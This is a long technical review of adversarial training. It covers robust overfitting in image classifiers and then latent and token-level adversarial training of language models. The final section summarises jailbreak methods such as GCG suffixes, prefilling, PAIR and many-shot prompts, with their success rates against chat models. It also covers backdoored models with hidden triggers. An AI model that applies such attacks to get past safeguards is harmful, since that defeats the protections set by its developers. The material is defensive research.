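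Adversarial training can also fail to converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier and an attacker may never converge if they take turns making their best response to each other, even though a robust solution exists. A full best response is a much larger change than one gradient step, so this result applies less directly to PGD training. *AT-Field* (2026) proves that training samples in different batches can interact in a way that makes gradient descent cycle. This conflict is between different images and could occur even if each image had only one worst-case perturbation.

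A third reply is that averaging gradients over a batch reduces the conflict. Suppose every image in a batch has tied examples like A and B, and the attack returns one of the two at random for each image. If s is the share of A minus the share of B, the average gradient is (1, 2s), and the update lowers the worst-case loss as long as s is between −1/4 and 1/4. The update would raise the loss every time with one image, 29% of the time with eight images, and less than 1% of the time with 128.

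This protection disappears if the attack favours one kind of example, since the batch then contains mostly A or mostly B. A random start may help for this reason. The averaging reply seems to be untested, but one could test it by measuring, at several batch sizes, how often an update raises the loss under a much stronger attack.

### A test on text classifiers

Raina and colleagues applied DDi to text. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ran PGD on the numerical vectors that represent the words. They tested the model with attacks on the text itself. The table gives accuracy in percent under PWWS, an attack that replaces words. The last column shows accuracy after they corrected the model's confidence during the attack.

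| Training | Examples per text | PGD steps | Under PWWS | With corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | – | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| PGD | 1 | 5 | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD, normalised gradient | 1 | 5 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| DDi | 3 | 3 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| DDi | 3 | 5 | 55.53 | 31.08 |
| DDi | 3 | 7 | 40.06 | 31.21 |
| DDi | 5 | 5 | 50.59 | 28.08 |
| DDi | 5 | 7 | 31.68 | 29.92 |

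Gradient masking made DDi with three attack steps seem more than twice as robust as PGD training. The model gave its predicted class an average probability of 99.97% on unmodified reviews, so changing a word barely moved the probabilities, and the attack couldn't use them to identify useful changes. Raina and colleagues divided the model's output scores by a constant, chosen to make its confidence more realistic, and searched for adversarial examples on this rescaled model. When they tried those examples on the original model, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

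They traced the overconfidence to the last step of DDi, which divides the gradient by its length. Without that division, the DDi model's average confidence was 96.98%, about the same as with ordinary training. PGD training with normalised gradients had the same problem, so combining several examples wasn't the cause. Normalising gives a batch with almost no remaining loss as much influence as a difficult one, which probably keeps pushing the scores apart. The CIFAR-10 results for DDi may need a similar check with an attack that rescaling can't weaken.

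With corrected confidence, DDi did somewhat better than PGD training when both used five attack steps. The difference was 4.3 points with three examples per text and 1.3 points with five, but the three-example result had a standard deviation of 4.61 points between runs. If neglected examples were the main problem, using five examples might be expected to work better than using three, but it didn't. Increasing the number of attack steps from three to five mattered more. These tests are also indirect, because the attacks replaced words, while the models had been trained to resist small changes to the word vectors.

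### From neglected examples to the wrong loss

Latorre and Cevher also co-wrote a different criticism of adversarial training with Robey, Pappas and colleagues. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that treating training as a contest over one shared loss has not produced enough robustness. As Cevher explains it, it makes sense for the network to minimise cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error, but an attacker who raises that bound doesn't necessarily cause an error.

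An attack that maximises cross-entropy can choose a change that leaves the network's answer correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose one change lowers the probability of the correct class to 30% and divides the rest evenly among nine wrong classes. The network still answers correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.20. Another change leaves the correct class at 45% and raises one wrong class to 50%. The network is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80, so the attack would choose the first change.

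Their method, BETA, instead runs a separate attack for each wrong class, maximising that class's lead over the correct one. It then trains the network, still with cross-entropy, on the example with the largest lead. This fixes the attacker's objective but doesn't remove the problem with ties, because the network still trains on one example per image. If two wrong classes are equally close, correcting the example for one could still make the other worse.

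## Is robust overfitting caused by the PGD examples?

PGD training with enough short steps seldom ends in catastrophic overfitting, but it does lead to robust overfitting, which develops more slowly. Late in training, the network keeps getting better at resisting PGD on its training images while getting worse on new ones. Most of the evidence suggests that this happens because the network memorises its training images, rather than because the PGD examples are narrow, although changing the attack can reduce the effect.

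### What happens late in training

Rice and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error, the share of test images misclassified under PGD-10, reached its lowest value of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Error on unmodified test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so a developer tracking only that figure would have missed the rise in robust error.

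The same thing happened on other datasets. The table gives robust test error in percent under ℓ∞ attacks. The final error is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The ImageNet result is the most dramatic but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, rather than training one from the start. Its final error varied widely between epochs. Its error on unmodified images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the network was getting worse in general, not only under attack.

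The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Applying it to PGD training erased much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which people regarded as a large improvement over PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 42.3%. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

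Choosing the best epoch by its test error makes the reported error slightly too low. When Rice and colleagues instead chose the epoch for a ResNet-18 using 1,000 held-out training images, robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best epoch on the test set.

A stronger attack exposes catastrophic overfitting even on training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with single-step attacks with steps small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Catastrophic overfitting destroyed robustness within one epoch in Pan's FGSM run, while robust overfitting develops over many epochs.

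### Memorised images or memorised perturbations

In robust overfitting, accuracy under PGD rises on the training images and falls on the test images. A network that had only learned to handle PGD's perturbations should handle them on new images too, as collapsed FGSM-trained networks do with FGSM's. The network must therefore have fitted something about the training images themselves.

The remaining, narrower possibility is that the network has memorised the particular perturbations PGD tends to find for each training image, and is still vulnerable to other changes to the same image. Attacking the training images from many new random starts, or with a different and stronger attack, would test this.

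Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255 for 1,000 epochs, after which it resisted that attack on 94.67% of its training images. A 20-step attack with twice the radius, 16/255, succeeded on 78.38% of the training images at epoch 60 but on only 34.86% at epoch 1,000. The network had become more resistant to perturbations much larger than those it trained on, which is hard to explain if it had memorised a few perturbations per image.

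The test isn't conclusive, because the stronger attack was still PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which can fail on very confident networks. Running AutoAttack on the training images would help settle this.

Results on test images are also evidence against overfitting to PGD. If a network came to depend on PGD's pattern late in training, the gap between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack should widen. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports both accuracies for the best and final weights of PGD-trained networks. From the best to the final weights, the gap narrowed from 4.9 to 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7 to 2.4 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it widened, but only from 7.9 to 8.7. The best weights were chosen by accuracy under PGD-10, so their gaps are probably a little too large, but this bias is unlikely to hide a substantial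 widening.

The examples PGD produces change as robust overfitting sets in. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, saved many checkpoints of a network during PGD training and used each one to perturb the whole training and test sets. They then trained a new network from scratch on each perturbed training set, with no further attack, and measured its error on the matching test set. On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between checkpoints 80 and 120, as robust overfitting began. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, it stayed low.

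Tian and Mao suggest that the perturbed images become harder to generalise from, and that this contributes to robust overfitting. Robust overfitting could also be what makes the images harder to generalise from. By checkpoint 120, the saved network has fitted the training images but not the test images, so PGD may perturb the two sets differently. A new network trained on one set would then do badly on the other because the sets no longer match. One could distinguish these explanations by perturbing only images that the saved network had never seen, then training on half of them and testing on the other half.

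They also found that the perturbations became shorter during training while their directions spread out. We would expect the opposite if robust overfitting happened because the PGD examples became less varied.

### Hard images

Memorising an unusual image does more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training, even if the inner attack is perfect. Suppose every image is a point on a line, and cats lie evenly between 0 and 10. The training set contains cats at 3 and 7 and one odd dog at 5. With ε = 0.5, a classifier that classifies the dog correctly under every permitted change must answer "dog" everywhere from 4.5 to 5.5. An attacker can then push any cat between 4 and 6 into that range. The classifier gets a tenth of new cats wrong without an attack and a fifth with one. It would get none wrong if it had ignored the dog.

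With ε = 0.05, the shares drop to 1% and 2%. In ordinary training the stretch labelled "dog" can be arbitrarily narrow, so memorising the dog does almost no harm. In d dimensions, the region from which an ℓ∞ attacker can reach the dog's ball has 2^d times the ball's volume. This is one way robust accuracy can fall sharply while accuracy on unmodified images barely changes.

Dong and colleagues give a similar explanation. Training pushes the network towards full confidence in the correct label, but some images are so close to another class that full confidence is not justified for their attacked versions. For those examples the label acts as noise, and a network that memorises them becomes less robust on other examples. Robust overfitting did not occur when ε was small, as the line example would suggest.

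Which images are hard also seems to depend on the data rather than on the particular training run. Dong and colleagues trained two networks separately and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means they put roughly 92% of image pairs in the same order.

They also tested whether networks can memorise attacked images by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. TRADES training, which computes a new iterated attack at every update, still reached nearly 100% accuracy on these labels under attack, so fresh attacks do not prevent memorisation. Plain PGD training failed to converge, apparently because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when the loss initially put most of its weight on unmodified images.

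Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested the role of hard images more directly. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss over training, then trained networks on subsets of 10,000 images. Networks trained with PGD on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, but those trained on random images did. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy was close to trivial throughout, and neither longer training nor another optimiser helped. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

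Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 images still gave useful accuracy on test images, but these images do harm when the network must also resist attacks on them. Liu and colleagues also proved, for logistic regression on simple synthetic data, that training on harder examples gives higher robust test error, and that the difference grows with ε. For a linear classifier, the worst change to an input has an exact formula, so this effect can occur without an imperfect attack.

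Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed images from training according to their current loss under attack. They seem to have found that removing images with a large loss did not stop robust overfitting, while removing those with a small loss did. They conclude that the overfitting comes from adversarial examples that have become too easy for the network.

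The two findings may describe the same images at different times. Liu and colleagues call an image hard if its loss is high on average over all epochs, whereas Yu and colleagues look at its loss at each update. An image that the network fails to fit for 100 epochs and then memorises has a high average loss but a small current one. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from such images, whose loss became small only after the first learning-rate cut. Dropping an image once its loss is small also works like early stopping for that image, since the network can't go on fitting it. One could check whether the findings describe the same images by taking those that Yu and colleagues removed and ranking them by average loss.

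### A network that outpaces its attacker

Real photographs are usually too far apart for an attacker to move a test image next to a memorised training image, the way one can in the line example. Wang and colleagues describe how the damage could instead spread through patterns that many images share. They build on the idea of a non-robust feature, a pattern that helps predict a class but that an attacker can add or remove with a small change.

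Suppose PGD adds a faint pattern typical of cats to a training photo of a dog, and the network classifies the result as a cat. While the learning rate is high, the network can't fit many such examples. After the learning rate is cut, the network can make finer adjustments, and it learns to classify this altered photo as a dog. It now partly associates the cat pattern with dogs, so an attacker can strengthen that pattern in a new photo of a cat and get the photo classified as a dog.

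If this account is right, a network that often mistook attacked training images of dogs for cats before the learning-rate cut should mistake attacked test images of cats for dogs more often after it. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation across pairs of classes rose steadily after the cut, and that there was almost none when the learning rate wasn't cut.

The learning rate clearly matters. Without a cut in the rate, robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training. With a cut, it began immediately afterward, no matter when the cut came. The size of the learning rate probably matters more than the sudden drop. When Rice and colleagues started SVHN training at a tenth of the usual rate, robust overfitting began before any cut. Smoother schedules also eventually led to it.

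Wang and colleagues describe training as a contest in which the network becomes too strong for its attacker after the learning-rate cut. One can restore the balance by strengthening the attack or by holding back the network, and they tried both. The table shows percent accuracy for ResNet-18 networks with averaged weights, tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Change after the first cut | Best | Final | Drop | Unmodified images, final |
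|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: PGD-10 at 8/255, rate divided by 10 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 | 84.94 |
| PGD-12 at 10/255 | 50.89 | 46.13 | 4.76 | 82.48 |
| PGD-15 at 12/255 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 3.33 | 80.25 |
| PGD-17 at 14/255 | 50.28 | 48.53 | 1.75 | 76.70 |
| PGD-20 at 16/255 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 1.05 | 73.11 |
| Rate divided by 4 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 | 85.38 |
| Rate divided by 1.5 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 | 82.39 |

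Strengthening the attack reduced the drop from 6.06 points to 1.05. But the stronger attacks also used a larger ball, which makes the training images harder to fit. That would slow memorisation even if PGD-10 had been a perfect attack within 8/255, so the result doesn't show that PGD-10 had missed important examples there. The stronger attacks also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by almost 12 points.

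The last row is the most informative about whether PGD's examples cause robust overfitting. The attack was still PGD-10 at 8/255, but a gentler learning-rate cut removed nearly all of the robust overfitting. If PGD's examples were enough to cause it, changing only the learning rate should not have had this effect.

When Wang and colleagues varied the training attack from no perturbation to PGD-25 at ε = 20/255, robust overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then decreased. They argue that weak attacks add few misleading patterns for the network to memorise, while very strong attacks add patterns that it can't memorise even after the learning rate is cut.

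### Giving the attack a different goal

Robey and colleagues blame the inner attack more directly. They argue that robust overfitting is an artefact of using an attack that raises cross-entropy, which is not the same as causing errors. Their attack, BETA, is meant to remove this mismatch by targeting each wrong class separately and looking for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one.

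BETA keeps ε at 8/255, unlike the stronger attacks that Wang and colleagues used, so it better tests whether the search inside the ball causes robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. "Best" means the weights that did best on validation images, and the number after each method is how many attack steps it uses.

| Trained with | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | BETA-10, best | BETA-10, last | Unmodified, last |
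|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 43.64 | 40.21 | 83.21 |
| TRADES-10 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 44.31 | 40.97 | 81.42 |
| BETA-5 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 42.62 | 42.61 | 86.67 |
| BETA-10 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.54 | 44.36 | 85.30 |
| BETA-20 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 46.91 | 45.90 | 81.72 |

Accuracy under PGD-40 fell by 6.5 points between the best and the last weights with PGD training, but by only 0.2 with BETA-10 training. With early stopping, PGD-10 and BETA-10 training produced about equally robust models, so the benefit of BETA-10 came mostly from avoiding the later decline.

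The size of that decline depends on the attack used to measure it. The PGD-trained network lost only 1.7 points under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its final weights also scored higher under APGD (42.62%) than under PGD-40 (39.45%), which is odd because APGD is normally the stronger attack. But Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 lost 5.2 points under AutoAttack, so the decline is not limited to PGD-40.

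BETA's results show that changing the attack inside the same ball can prevent robust overfitting, but they don't show that the mismatch with cross-entropy caused it. BETA also computes about nine times as many attack gradients as PGD with the same number of steps, because each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes. A fair control would run PGD from nine random starts and keep the result with the highest cross-entropy. Another would use BETA's scoring rule in a single attack. Comparing networks at the same robust accuracy on training images would also help, in case BETA works by making those images harder to fit.

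The mismatch also doesn't explain when robust overfitting occurs. PGD maximises cross-entropy throughout training, at every ε and learning rate, but robust overfitting appears only late in training, at larger ε and at low learning rates. The mismatch may matter little in practice for PGD-trained networks, since Croce and Hein found that changing the attack's loss hardly altered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network.

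These interventions suggest that robust overfitting depends on both the attack and the learning rate. Robey and colleagues avoided it by changing the attack, even though they cut the learning rate, while Wang and colleagues only had to change the learning rate. The choice of attack therefore affects how easily a network memorises its training images, but ordinary PGD examples don't make robust overfitting inevitable.

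### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study which features a network stops using when it overfits. Some features are common to several classes, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. A wheel helps to rule out a frog, though it can't settle whether the image shows a car or a truck.

They measure how much a network relies on such features from its last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. For class i, they collect the products in a vector:

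$$A_i(x)=\big(g(x)_1W_{i1},\,\dots,\,g(x)_nW_{in}\big)$$

Here g(x) contains the n features the network computes for an attacked image x, and W contains the weights. They average this vector over the test images of each class and compare two classes by the cosine between their averages. A high cosine means the network uses many of the same features for both classes.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, these similarities grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had shrunk considerably by epoch 200. In one example, the best network focused on a whole car, including its wheels, while the final network focused only on the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

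Wei and colleagues think the labels cause robust overfitting. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is the probability the network gives that class minus the probability in the label. Suppose wheels lead the network to give an attacked image of a car a 10% chance of being a truck. The usual label gives trucks 0%, so training keeps pushing the truck score down, and the network can lower it by relying less on wheels. If the label gave trucks 10%, the gradient on the truck score would be zero.

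Knowledge distillation can provide such labels by training the network to match the predictions of an already trained teacher. Wei and colleagues report that distillation can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. They also report no large difference in shared features between the best and final weights of distilled networks.

This account fits well with memorisation. A network that has memorised an image no longer needs shared features such as wheels to classify it, so losing those features could be a result of overfitting instead of its cause. Distillation doesn't separate the two possibilities, because softer labels also discourage the network from memorising hard images with full confidence. To separate them, one would have to keep the usual labels, force the network to preserve its shared features, and see whether robust accuracy still fell. Both explanations concern the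 labels rather than the variety of PGD's examples.

### How much the remedies help

Most remedies make the training images harder to memorise without changing the inner attack. The table gives figures from Wang and colleagues' comparison, showing percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | Wide ResNet, best | Wide ResNet, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
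| PGD | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12 | 49.09 | 52.88 | 50.56 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 49.82 | 49.37 | 53.59 | 53.55 |
| Weight perturbation (AWP) | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.67 | 49.59 | 55.11 | 53.60 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |

Weight averaging alone raised both the best and the final accuracy but didn't reduce the drop between them. The average had a decay rate of 0.999, so it mostly reflected the last 1,000 updates, or less than three epochs. Such an average can stay accurate through a sudden collapse, but over a decline of 100 epochs its accuracy falls along with that of the current weights.

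Dong and colleagues introduced temporal ensembling to adversarial training. It uses a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image as a soft label, and penalises the network for moving away from it. Predictions on hard images therefore keep some of their earlier uncertainty. In their experiments, this reduced the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 1.0, while plain label smoothing reduced it only to 4.6. The difference supports the idea that particular images cause the overfitting, since only temporal ensembling adapts to each image.

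AWP trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, combines weight averaging with a gentler learning-rate cut and a penalty on predictions that differ from the averaged network's. It took about 3% longer per epoch than PGD training and lost no robust accuracy by the end of training. With ReBAT, robust accuracy on training images was about 65% at epoch 200, compared with more than 80% for plain PGD training, so the network had memorised less.

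More data should help if memorisation is the problem, and to some extent it does. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them. The lowest robust error fell to 40.2%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping alone. No other remedy they tried clearly improved on early stopping. The final error with the extra data still averaged 47.1%, but it varied by several points between epochs, and they attribute the gap between the lowest and final errors to this variation rather than to robust overfitting. Changing the existing images helped less. The final error was 48.8% with cutout, which hides a patch of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images.

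Generated images can supply even more data. Robey and colleagues tested a network from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 work on generated training data, and it kept 66.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is far above the figures in the table, but the network was also much larger, and we can't tell from a single score whether its robustness declined during training.

Recent work still treats robust overfitting as unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark scores each method at its best checkpoint, so it doesn't measure how much weight averaging reduces the later decline in robust accuracy.

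Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report no robust overfitting with their method in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*. They add a small module, called an adapter, to a trained network. In one version they train only the adapter and leave the original network fixed. They compute the attacks on the original network, assuming an attacker can download it but can't see the adapter.

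Wu and colleagues' results resemble overfitting to an attack. One version classified 97.6% of images correctly under PGD but only 94.3% of unmodified images, so the perturbations were making the images easier to classify, as in label leaking. Because the original network never changes, the attack doesn't change as the adapter learns, and the adapter may have learned only to recognise the perturbations. They acknowledge that if an attacker gains access to the adapter, robustness falls to that of the original network.

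## Does the same problem arise in language models?

Language models can overfit to the attacks they train on, most clearly when developers store the attacks and reuse them. But the inner attack must work differently on text, because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list), and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount, as they can with a pixel.

### Searching over tokens or activations

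The model converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and each layer then computes new vectors, called activations. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along that gradient usually produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an attack that uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to add ten tokens to the end of a text. In each round, the attack lists 256 promising replacements per position, runs the model on 128 of these candidates, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A round therefore takes 128 model runs to change one token, while a PGD step changes every coordinate using one gradient.

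Developers can avoid this search by running PGD on the embeddings or on the activations of a later layer. He et al. estimate that each training step on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B took 167 trillion calculations when they perturbed activations, compared with 3,750 trillion when they trained on GCG examples.

### Latent adversarial training

Perturbing activations during training is called latent adversarial training (LAT). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a part f that turns a text x into activations and a part g that turns activations into an output. The objective is the usual one with the perturbation moved inside the model:

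$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

They also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, so that the attack is less likely to move them to a region the model never uses.

This attack only tries to make the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attack a target as well. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, and the attack minimises

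$$-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The model then trains on the same loss with r and c exchanged. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests with both answers, and a batch of ordinary requests.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations for the harmful requests at several layers. Sheshadri and colleagues used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2, and perturbed only the positions of the request, not those of the answer.
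3. Holding the weights fixed, take several PGD steps that make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. After each step, project each layer's perturbation back into its own ℓ2 ball.
4. Holding the perturbations fixed, update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. In the same update, train on the ordinary requests without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful.
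5. Draw the next batches and start a new attack.

He and colleagues' version of LAT starts from a random perturbation and takes eight steps of length ε/5. The steps add up to 1.6ε, so the search can reach the edge of the ε-ball, as in PGD training on images.

### Several weight updates for one attack

PGD training on images normally makes one weight update per attack, and so do He and colleagues. Other methods make several. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes four weight updates after 16 attack steps, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) makes two after eight.

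Neither description states whether the perturbation is recomputed between updates, and neither includes a comparison of different numbers of steps or updates. A round with 16 steps and four updates takes 20 gradient computations if the perturbation stays the same, and 68 if it is recomputed before every update. For eight steps and two updates, the totals are 10 and 18. Free training on images also reuses a batch for several updates, but it adjusts the perturbation after each one.

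When the perturbation stays fixed, every update after the first trains the model against an attack computed on older weights. This carries the same risk as training on stored examples. The effect is probably small here because the learning rates are low (at most 8 × 10⁻⁵), the recipes train only small added modules, and the attack is recomputed on the new weights in the next round.

A developer could check for this overfitting by attacking the same batch again after the last update of a round and comparing the model's loss on the old and new perturbations. Training with one, two, four and eight updates per attack, with the same total number of updates, would show whether the overfitting affects the finished model.

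### Stored prompts and a refreshed pool

Searching over tokens takes so much computation that developers have a strong reason to store the adversarial examples they find and reuse them. Raina and colleagues tested the simplest version of this on their film-review classifier. They attacked an ordinary model once with DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and added the resulting examples to the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent when each attack is run afresh on the finished model. BAE and TextFooler replace whole words.

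| Training | DeepWordBug | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 20.11 | 31.39 | 17.82 |
| Stored DeepWordBug examples | 37.43 | 34.74 | 22.36 |
| PGD on embeddings | 26.05 | 33.65 | 19.92 |

Training on stored examples raised accuracy by 17 points under DeepWordBug, the attack that produced them, and by only three to five points under the other two attacks. This looks like overfitting to the attack method, but PGD training also raised accuracy most under DeepWordBug, so that attack may be easier to resist.

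The stored examples still helped somewhat against new DeepWordBug attacks, whereas stored PGD examples made Rivas and Frank's models worse than models trained without adversarial examples. One possible reason is that what a model learns from a misspelling remains useful when its weights change. Stored text doesn't always help, though. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, training on examples generated once worked no better than training on random synonyms.

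R2D2, introduced with the HarmBench benchmark of harmful requests, lies between stored and fresh attacks because it keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and refreshes it during training. In the version that He and colleagues ran, each round uses GCG to attack 200 texts and adds the results to the pool. The model then trains on 800 draws from the pool, weighted towards recent and high-loss examples, and on 200 unmodified texts. This training takes 200 weight updates, so the model changes far more between attacks than it does in LAT.

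After five such rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, a new GCG attack still succeeded on 58% of film reviews. The model may have overfitted to the prompts in its pool, or five rounds may have been too few. Testing the finished model on those prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because resistance to nearly all of them would suggest overfitting.

In another experiment, He and colleagues removed some neurons from a copy of Pythia-1.4B, a smaller language model, to save computation. They computed the perturbations on this copy and trained the full model on them. GCG then succeeded on 26% of texts when the copy was intact, 33% when it lacked a quarter of the neurons in the pruned layers, and 89% when it lacked half. With only 100 test texts, the difference between 26% and 33% could be chance, but the jump to 89% is too large for that. Newly computed perturbations therefore give little protection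 if they don't harm the model being trained.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

LAT never trains on adversarial text, so any robustness it gives against text attacks has to transfer from training on perturbed activations. He et al. measured this transfer on three classification tasks. The table gives the percentage of texts on which GCG succeeded.

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | PGD on embeddings | LAT |
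|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Spam detection, Pythia-1.4B | 96 | 11 | – | 29 |
| Password matching, Pythia-1.4B | 92 | 4 | – | 88 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) transferred very well to film reviews but hardly at all to password matching. The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix makes up a third to almost half of the attacked text. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly when the suffix is about as long as the prompt.

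Two details of the experiment make the comparison less certain. The test attack ran for only ten rounds, fewer than GCG runs in R2D2 training, so a longer attack might break more of the LAT models. According to He and colleagues, R2D2 training also attacked texts from the same split they used for testing, which would make R2D2 look better than it is.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat models on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-2-7B-chat. GCG and AutoPrompt search for tokens to add to the prompt. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer, and in PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column shows results for an attack that combines GCG with a long prompt full of examples.

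| Training | GCG | AutoPrompt | Prefilling | PAIR | Many examples and GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.8 | 8.2 | 27.7 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| PGD on embeddings | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts, did better against GCG and AutoPrompt but worse against the other three attacks, as one would expect from mild overfitting to a kind of attack. The differences are small, and the one for prefilling is within the variation between runs, but a second automatic grader ranked the two methods in the same order as the first on each attack. R2D2 was also more robust than the original model against all five attacks, so most of its robustness transferred.

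Adding LAT to embedding training gave the best robustness on average. On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the combined training. For PAIR, the rates were 14.3% and 3.3%. Prefilling succeeded less often even though it changes the answer and training had perturbed only the request.

The objective of the training attack also mattered. When the attack only made refusals less likely, without steering the model towards a harmful answer, the trained model did about as well or slightly worse under most attacks but much worse under GCG and prefilling.

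Assogba and colleagues tested LAT against 12 jailbreaks based on templates or rewritten requests. On three of four models, LAT reached higher peak safety than their own method, which adjusts activations while the model runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods made the model about equally safe, but LAT reduced its general usefulness more.

Backdoors are a harder test of transfer, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five chat models with hidden triggers and trained them without using the triggers. One model's answers to triggered prompts initially averaged −12.9 on a reward model's scale, where higher is safer. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training (LAT) raised it to 2.7. But Casper and colleagues found settings in which adversarial training, with perturbed embeddings or with LAT, made a language model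 respond more strongly to its trigger.

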